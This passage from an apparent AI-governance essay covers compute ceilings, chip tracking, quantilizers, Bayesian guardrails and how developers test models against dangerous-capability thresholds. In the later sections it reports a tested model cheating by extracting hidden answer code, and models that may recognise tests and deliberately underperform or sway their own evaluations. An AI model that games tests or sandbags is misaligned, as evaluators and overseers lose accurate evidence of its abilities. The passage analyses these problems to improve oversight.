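Governments can enforce a ceiling only if they know where the chips are and what they are used for. Under the MIRI draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and could destroy broken ones only under supervision. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to give officials access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

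Smaller clusters could stay outside this system because they are slow. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, about ten weeks to reach 10²³ and about two years to reach 10²⁴. But the ceiling for further training of existing models is 10²³ FLOP, so a determined group could exceed it on a cluster that inspectors never visit.

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre proposes building much of the enforcement into the chips. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, and an overseer can check the chip's location by timing its signed replies. If a reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. To limit the size of a cluster, chips could connect only to others on an approved list. They could also stop working unless the overseer keeps renewing a licence.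 At first, developers would report good-faith estimates of their computation every quarter. Later, each model output would come with cryptographic certificates.

Enforcing limits on computing power depends on finding the chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make nearly all of them. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and governments may not want foreign inspectors in military data centres. Inspectors who get in have to distinguish training from ordinary use without seeing everything the chips process. If rival countries don't trust the monitoring, the last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would also end all permitted uses.

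Someone could also cheat by spreading one training run over many small clusters. A thousand clusters of 16 H100s could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under a day, although slow connections between them would make the run take considerably longer. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so such a run would be illegal, but someone would still have to notice it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might be able to disguise that traffic.

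No country appears to have adopted a hard ceiling on training, so nobody has tested these measures together at scale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### Why a fixed ceiling loosens

As training methods improve, the computation needed for a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first took C₀ will take, after t years,

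$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

Scher and colleagues assume, based on historical trends, that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year from now at the lowest rate and about 1.7 × 10²³ at the highest.

| Yearly fall | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
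|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

At the threefold rate, developers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁵ FLOP models in about two years. At the 60-fold rate, training such a model after two years would take less computation than the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring starts under the MIRI draft. Even the thousandfold gap between the proposed ceilings equals only a little over six years of progress at the threefold rate.

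The limit on unmonitored clusters weakens in the same way. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and about two after two years to give the same assurance as today. Before the end of the third year, inspectors would have to monitor single chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

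Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. A regulator that lowers its ceiling on a fixed schedule would have no warning of the next jump.

All three proposals let an authority lower the ceiling, but the authority has to know how far to lower it. If it cuts the ceiling to a third each year while the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a sixth, the effective computation allowed for training still doubles every year, reaching 32 times the original level after five years. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days either the United States or China could veto the change. Lowering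 the ceiling doesn't affect models that developers have already trained.

A cap on computing power probably does little to slow the algorithmic research that makes the cap less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many past improvements researchers could still have discovered under various limits, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research too. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and governments would check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, which makes enforcement somewhat more feasible than it sounds. But Barnett points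 out that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI can do the research itself.

### Computation in use and training on other models' outputs

Developers can also use more computation each time a model answers, by letting it reason for longer or by picking the best of many attempts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes a hypothetical capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it uses more computation to answer. He finds that the EU threshold imposes no duties on this additional computation. A US reporting rule for models above 10²⁶ FLOP, since revoked by the government, did not either.

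*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a rough measure that counts both kinds of computation:

$$S = a \log C_{\text{training}} + b \log C_{\text{use}}$$

If the weights a and b are equal, a developer that cuts training computation a hundredfold can make up for it by using a hundred times as much computation when running the model. If training has twice the weight, the developer needs ten thousand times as much. A regulator would have to choose the weights, and the right ones may well differ between tasks such as writing an essay and searching for a flaw in software.

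Aguirre limits both how fast a system can compute and how much computation can go into an answer. The speed limit is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s at full speed. The limit on total computation is 10²⁷ FLOP, including the training. If training a model took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 10²⁶ would remain for any one answer, enough for about eleven and a half days at the speed limit. These limits still leave a lot of room, since a system running at the speed limit can perform nearly 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

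Barnett notes that if dangerous abilities appear only when a model runs with a great deal of computation, they may require large clusters that governments already monitor. Ordinary use needs far less computation, and a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, so he wants to prevent such a model from being trained. Ansari assessed 20 technical measures for governing AI in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial operation. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

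Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", creates a different gap. The student picks up much of the teacher's ability, but if the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP and the student 10²³, a rule that counts only the student's training misses 99.9% of the computation behind it. Aguirre would count both. The Commission's guidelines take a similar approach to deciding whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

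Counting the computation behind a model's training data as well as the computation used to train the model is fair but hard to do. A company that trains on answers from a competitor's model may not know how much computation the competitor used. Much of the text on the internet now also comes from AI. Aguirre would stop tracing computation back wherever a person had significantly changed the material, but nobody could check this for billions of web pages.

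Fine-tuning is another way to build on earlier computation. It typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For DeepSeek-R1, a free Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1% is 4 × 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft would allow such a run only with inspectors' approval.

### Choosing at random among good actions

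Researchers have also proposed limits on how an AI agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, selects each action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest score tends to exploit any mistake in the scoring. In *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that instead picks at random from the actions that score well.

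The designer first chooses a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as those a careful employee might take. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 1%, it picks one of the best ten. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to the base distribution.

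Discarding the rest of the distribution can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If P(a) is the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability and c(a) the harm, which cannot be negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even when nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions is a disaster that happens to score very well. The employee would take it once in 1,000 choices and the quantilizer once in ten, or 100 times as often. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action might choose it every time.

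To use the bound as a risk cap, the designer has to know how safe the base distribution is. If the employee has a 1 in a million chance of causing a disaster and the cap is 1 in 10,000, q can be as low as 1%. But if the employee's true chance is 1 in 10,000, the quantilizer's risk at that q may be as high as 100 times the cap. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions would come from and how to estimate their expected harm. It also warns that lowering q may seem to improve the agent's performance until it suddenly fails. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could set its own cut-off as it learns.

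The bound also weakens if the agent applies the rule step by step. With q = 10%, each choice can be up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so a particular sequence of five choices can be up to 100,000 times as likely. The agent could keep the factor at ten by drawing a whole plan at once, but it would then need a trusted distribution over whole plans. That is harder to supply because people rarely carry out the same long plan thousands of times.

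Developers already use a closely related method when they generate n answers and keep the best. Any given answer is then at most n times as likely as in a single attempt. This part of the guarantee is simple arithmetic, so it holds at any scale. But the base distribution is the model's own behaviour, and nobody appears to have shown that a frontier model behaves safely enough for the bound to offer much protection.

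### Blocking actions that seem too risky

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, instead proposes a guardrail that directly estimates the probability that an action will cause a specified kind of harm. The guardrail makes this estimate before the agent acts and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a bound. The designer no longer needs a trusted base distribution, but the estimates must be trustworthy.

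Averaging over different theories of how the world works can hide a serious risk. Suppose the guardrail uses three theories, with a 90%, 9% and 1% chance of being true. The action has no chance of causing harm under the first, a 0.1% chance under the second and a 20% chance under the third. The weighted average is about 0.2%, so a guardrail that limits the average to 1% would allow the action.

Bengio and his co-authors look for a plausible theory that predicts a high chance of harm. In the simpler version of their method, the guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the highest product. Here that is the third theory, so the guardrail puts the risk at 20% and rejects the action.

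This estimate is never too low once the evidence has made the true theory the most probable one. Any false theory is then less probable, so it can only have the higher product if it predicts a higher chance of harm. Before then, the estimate can be too low. Suppose the true theory has a probability of 1% and predicts a 20% chance of harm, while a false theory has a probability of 50% and predicts a 1% chance. The false theory has the higher product, so the guardrail would put the risk at 1% instead of 20%.

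The guarantee therefore holds only if the true theory is among those the guardrail considers and there is enough evidence to favour it. The guardrail must also calculate the probabilities accurately, and someone must define harm precisely enough for the guardrail to predict it. The simpler version also assumes that observations are independent, but an agent's actions affect what it observes next. A second version drops this assumption, but its bound depends on how probable the true theory was before any evidence came in, which nobody knows. Bengio and his co-authors list open problems to solve before their results could become practical guardrails. There appears to be no public demonstration that a frontier system meets these conditions.

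The guardrail is central to the "Scientist AI" programme, which Bengio and colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want to build an AI that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. People could use it for research or to screen the actions of agents they trust less. If the AI really had no goals, it would have no motive to approve a harmful action, but its estimates could still be wrong.

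### How small risks add up

An AI system may take a very large number of actions, and the risks accumulate as they do when someone keeps trying to get past a filter. If each of a million independent actions has a 1 in a million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

To keep the total risk to 1 in 10,000, the designer would have to limit the risk of each action to about 1 in 10 billion. This limit works even if the actions are not independent, because the chance of at least one harm can never exceed the sum of the chances for each action. The 63% figure does depend on independence. If a guardrail misjudges a whole class of actions, harms will tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one harm is lower, but a failure may cause thousands of them.

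A system could also keep a running total of its estimated risk and stop when the total reaches the cap. A cap of 1 in 10,000 per year would allow 10,000 actions at 1 in 100 million each, or ten at 1 in 100,000. This lets the system take an occasional riskier action when the benefit is worth the risk. If many copies run at once, they have to share one total.

Some actions are harmful only in combination. An attacker might have one copy of an AI system order a chemical and another look up how to process it. A guardrail that checks each request alone could rate both as almost harmless, so its estimate of harm has to include what an action makes possible later and what other copies are doing.

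Testing alone cannot confirm such small probabilities. To be 95% confident that the chance of harm per action is below 1 in 10 billion, testers would have to observe about 30 billion independent actions under real-use conditions without any harm.

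## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

To check a capability threshold, testers have to find out whether a model has a certain ability, such as guiding a biology graduate through making a pathogen, rather than confirm a probability as small as 1 in 10 billion. But they can't let anyone attempt the dangerous task itself, so they have to infer the answer from safer substitutes.

### Where the evidence comes from

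Automated tests are the easiest way to gather evidence. A developer gives the model a set of tasks, such as hacking exercises or questions about laboratory work, and software marks the answers. The developer can repeat the same tests on every version of the model. However, software can only mark tasks whose answers it can check, and much of a real attack depends on judgement, materials and manual skill.

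In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what it gives them. They can spot an error that would make a convincing plan fail, which an automated test might miss. But few people have the expertise, and two experts may rate the same answer differently.

Uplift trials compare people who have access to the model with people who don't. They come closest to measuring what a risk model needs, but they are slow and expensive, so most have been small. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, seven chemists in its trial on new chemical agents used the model and three used only the internet. Suppose each chemist had either passed or failed, and five of the seven with the model passed but only one of the three without it. Even if the model gave no help, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance a third of the time.

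After release, developers can also study how people use the model. Anthropic found five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026). Such evidence comes from real users, but it arrives late and covers only the people the company caught. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* adds that these users hid the purpose of their work and that Anthropic could not always tell weapons research from legitimate medicine. None of the five cases involved the company's most capable models.

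### Rule-out tests

A rule-out test is one that any model with the dangerous ability would pass. If a model fails, evaluators conclude that it lacks the ability. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions about growing viruses probably can't guide a novice through the whole process. Passing doesn't show that a model has the ability, because a model that answers every question might still be unable to guide the novice.

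Failing a test shows that a model is below the threshold only if the test is easier than the real task. If the test is harder, or merely different, a model can fail it and still be dangerous. For instance, a test might require the model to finish a job alone, while a real attacker could step in whenever it got stuck. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation.

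Bayes' rule shows how much depends on elicitation. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let s be the chance that a model with the ability passes, and f the chance that a model without it passes. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that, before testing, the chance that a model has the ability (p) is 20%, and that a model without the ability would pass the test 30% of the time (f). With good elicitation, a model with the ability might pass 99% of the time (s), and a failure would cut the chance that the tested model has it from 20% to 0.4%. With poor elicitation, s might be only 60%, and the same failure would leave the chance at 12.5%.

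### Elicitation

Developers usually start by testing a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested versions from several points in training, some without safety training, and based its assessment on the highest score any version achieved.

Allowing more attempts also raises the score. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 96% chance of solving the task at least once in 30. Anthropic used 30 attempts on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that Murray and colleagues used in their risk models, and Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the exercises. Counting any success makes sense for hacking, since an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again. It makes less sense for laboratory work, where a novice with 30 different protocols may be unable to tell which one is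 right.

The software around a model, often called a scaffold, can affect a test result as much as the number of attempts. On one automated test of AI research, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. If the limit for that test had been between the two scores, the choice of scaffold would have determined whether the model exceeded it.

A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and evaluators can't be sure how much more it can do. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. A test can also allow too little time or too few tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). In a test of designing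 RNA sequences, Anthropic gave its models two hours of tool use and a million tokens, but a well-funded weapons programme would very likely allow more.

### What a clean record proves

Testers often want to show that something almost never happens, such as a filter letting through a dangerous answer. If it happens with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing it zero times in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

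$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is accurate once n reaches a few dozen, and the exact formula gives somewhat lower figures for smaller samples.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

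Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 47,000 trials in total, with no other failures. Software can run that many requests through a filter, but no developer could run 30,000 trials with people in a laboratory.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 100 questions and reword each one 300 times, they have 30,000 requests but may have little more evidence than 100 independent trials would give. The bound also applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. A filter that never failed on English questions from hired testers could still fail often in another language. Attackers make this worse because they look for the few requests that work instead of choosing at random. If a filter fails on 1 in 10,000 requests, all of those failures could come from one trick that works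 every time.

### A randomised trial with novices

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and told participants what to achieve but not how. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

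The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

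That range is too wide to settle whether the models crossed a threshold. In the hypothetical biological attack used earlier to derive a threshold, a model needed safeguards once it made success 1.5 times as likely, and this trial can't rule out an effect that large. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 320 people in each group.

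The results for partial progress were more favourable to AI. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gain of 13.5 percentage points (95% interval roughly −2 to 29). The average gain is below the 25-point cut-off that Raman and colleagues proposed for any single stage of an attack, but the upper end of the interval is above it.

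Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. It still suggests that models of that period gave novices modest help and probably did not triple their chance of success.

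Elicitation was weak in this trial, perhaps realistically so. Two in five people in the AI group never showed the model a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and more practised users might have got more help from the same models. Developers have since released much more capable ones. The researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did with the tested tasks.

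### Three readings of one model's time horizon

A measurement can also fail because the model does not do the task as intended. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

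When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

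| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How evaluators count cheating matters so much because a capable model's time horizon depends on a few long tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success and 60% if they leave those five tasks out. Its time horizon is below a day under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and above a day under the other two.

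None of these rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a task it did not do. Excluding the attempt avoids both errors, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, doing so left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

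METR considers none of the three time-horizon figures a robust measurement, and they contributed little to its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based that conclusion, which may well be correct, mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

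The measurement worked well for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was low enough that the uncertainty did not undermine METR's finding that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

### Models that recognise a test

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see. It would be harder to detect a model that recognised a test and behaved better than usual, or deliberately did worse than it could. Either would weaken the evidence from a rule-out test, because a model that failed could have held back rather than lacked the ability.

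In the earlier example with good elicitation, failing the test cut the chance that the model had the dangerous ability to 0.4%. If there is a 10% chance that a capable model fails on purpose, the chance that it has the ability after a failure is about 3.7%, roughly ten times as high. Running the test again may not help, since a model that fails on purpose once may do so every time. The rule of three would not apply because the trials would not be independent.

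Some evidence suggests this concern is realistic. During its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic noticed that a version without safeguards considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. The company did not think this changed its conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

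METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved visibly, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, since that model might be safer or might have learned to hide them. METR thinks outsiders can't tell which is true by testing a finished model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

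The model under test may also affect the testing. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix and analyse the tests of Opus 4.6 when time was short. The company saw no sign that the model had interfered, but acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could influence results this way.

### Anthropic's decisions on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic combined these kinds of evidence in 2026 to decide whether Mythos 5 had crossed its thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons. In June it treated the model as having crossed the non-novel threshold, though it said it could not be fully confident either way. The model gave specific, usable information that would save even experts substantial time. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

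Most of the evidence on novel weapons came from small groups. Besides the chemists, Anthropic recruited five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user, to work on a catastrophic biological scenario. In a separate exercise with a beneficial goal, six biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours, and independent experts graded the results. Internal and external specialists who red-teamed the model praised its command of the literature and its ability to connect different fields.

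Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was too weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts. But it thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team and materially improve the team's chances of making a new weapon. It also thought the model might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. The decision therefore depended on the wording that Mowshowitz later criticised for covering only models that replace scarce experts.

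Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) relies mainly on automated tests. The company ran no red-teaming or uplift trials on weapons because it did not consider the model more capable than Mythos 5. It assumed that Opus 5 had crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons because it had already assumed this about weaker models. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a test of practical virology, while experts averaged 0.22. On two longer virology tasks, it reached the level Anthropic considers notable.

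On two tests relevant to novel weapons, Opus 5 matched or slightly exceeded Mythos 5 on several measures. On one of them, the RNA test, Opus 5's average score beat at least three quarters of the 57 skilled people who had also taken it. Anthropic calls the abilities in these tests "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences, so passing them does not show that a model has crossed the threshold. But once a model passes, the tests can no longer rule that out, so Anthropic had to find other grounds for its decision.

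Anthropic found weaknesses in Opus 5 partly through an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 completed all 30 designs in its single run, while an early version of Opus 5 failed to complete the project in either of its two runs. Two failures are weak evidence, because by the exact version of the rule of three they are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. Anthropic also describes broader weaknesses, such as Opus 5's tendency to get lost in checking its own work, so its decision about the model does not rest on this experiment alone.

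The uncertainty in the decision on Mythos 5 also carries over to the decision on Opus 5. If Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for novel weapons, Opus 5 could have crossed it too, despite being somewhat weaker.

### When models pass the tests

A rule-out test is useful only while models fail it. Once they pass, the test is saturated, and the developer needs a harder one or another kind of evidence.

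This happened to Anthropic's tests for automated AI research in February 2026. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would have ruled this out if Opus 4.6 had scored below certain levels, but the model roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. None thought Opus 4.6 could do the whole job with existing or near-future software around it, but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful software.

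This is why Anthropic found the decision harder and more subjective than it would like. Its employees know the work well, so their opinions are useful, but they were judging their own company's product shortly before release. Outsiders also can't repeat a survey of impressions as they can an automated test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but argued that the process behind it "is breaking down".

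The same assessment found that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyberattack tests, so the company could no longer use them to track progress. By August, its most concrete tests of AI research had begun to saturate too, which made Anthropic less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026).

Harder tests can postpone the loss of clear evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but they probably can't prevent it. To rule out the ability, a test has to be easier than the real task but still hard enough that current models fail it. As models approach the threshold, the range of difficulty that meets both conditions narrows. Just below the threshold, any test that a model still fails is about as hard as the real task, and the model may fail because of some feature of the test that an attacker would never encounter.

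Anthropic says in its July 2026 policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is understandable when tests stop being useful within months, but it gives the company more freedom to choose its evidence after seeing the results.

### Safeguards as a precaution

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections, for Claude Opus 4, because its tests could not rule out the level of help with weapons that called for them (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). The company has since treated later models the same way, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, *Transparency Hub*).

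This reverses the burden of proof. The developer no longer needs evidence that a model is dangerous before protecting it, and must instead have evidence of safety before leaving the protections off. The case for doing so depends on the costs. If p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, L the expected loss from leaving it unprotected in that case and C the cost of the safeguards, precaution is worthwhile when

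$$p \times L > C$$

For example, if the safeguards cost $10 million and the expected loss is $1 billion, the developer should apply them once the chance exceeds 1%. The cost should include harm to legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher whose questions the filters block.

Applying safeguards as a precaution also reduces what outsiders learn. Anthropic says that once it has the safeguards for a threshold in place, it may explain in less detail whether a model has crossed that threshold. This saves effort on a question that no longer affects the release, but it leaves less evidence of how far past the threshold the model is, which matters if the safeguards were designed for a model that had only just crossed it.

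Anthropic's policy required a report on sabotage risk only for models above the AI research threshold, but the company wrote one for Opus 4.6 as a precaution. A report is far less of a burden than new security systems or a delayed release, so the company could write one without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

The choice was harder for Mythos 5 and novel weapons. Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, and planned to give only vetted users access to the full biological abilities. These precautions were close to its plan for models above the threshold, although it had decided that Mythos 5 was below it. Anthropic did not raise security to the level it recommends for the whole industry for models above the threshold, and it thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a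 significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the weights. A developer can only use safeguards that it already has or can build in time, and these may not be enough at the higher thresholds.

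## Keeping a limit valid while capabilities grow

A test measures one model with one set of tools on one day. Even if the developer interprets the result correctly and installs the right safeguards, the risk can later exceed the limit without anyone breaking a rule.

### How risk moves after a test

The next training run produces a model that the old tests didn't cover, but the risk from a model already tested can grow too. For example, suppose a model would pose a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year without safeguards, and its safeguards remove 95% of that. The residual risk is 1 in 20,000, half of a cap of 1 in 10,000. If the company widens access and the number of would-be attackers using the model doubles, the risk reaches the cap. If better prompting and software then raise the attackers' chance of success by 50%, the risk rises to 1.5 times the cap. If a new jailbreak then cuts the share of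 risk removed by the safeguards from 95% to 90%, the risk doubles to three times the cap. Repeating the original test would still give the same score, because the model hasn't changed.

Companies may also give a model more autonomy as they come to trust it, for example by letting it run code without approval. An error that a person would once have caught can then do damage. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. A model can cross this threshold without further training if a company gives it more access.

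Safeguards against misuse weaken as attackers learn to get around them. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on known chemical and biological weapons, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt. Theft of a model's weights weakens safeguards more abruptly, because the developer can't patch the stolen copy.

When a rival releases a model, the total risk to the public rises, but the marginal risk of every similar model falls. The release can also free a developer from a commitment to delay. Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has or will soon have a model above its AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

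### The sixfold margin

A safety margin is the gap between the point that triggers safeguards and the point where danger is thought to begin. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, measured its margin in effective computation, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. If a model passed the tests, a model with up to six times as much effective computation was also supposed to be below the danger point.

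The policy set a testing interval to match this margin. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the original rule, under which Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective computation, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. A model just below the alarm could therefore quadruple in effective computation before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

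In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. In one area of risk, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Its methods could not predict such margins with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed tests that would elicit less of the models' abilities.

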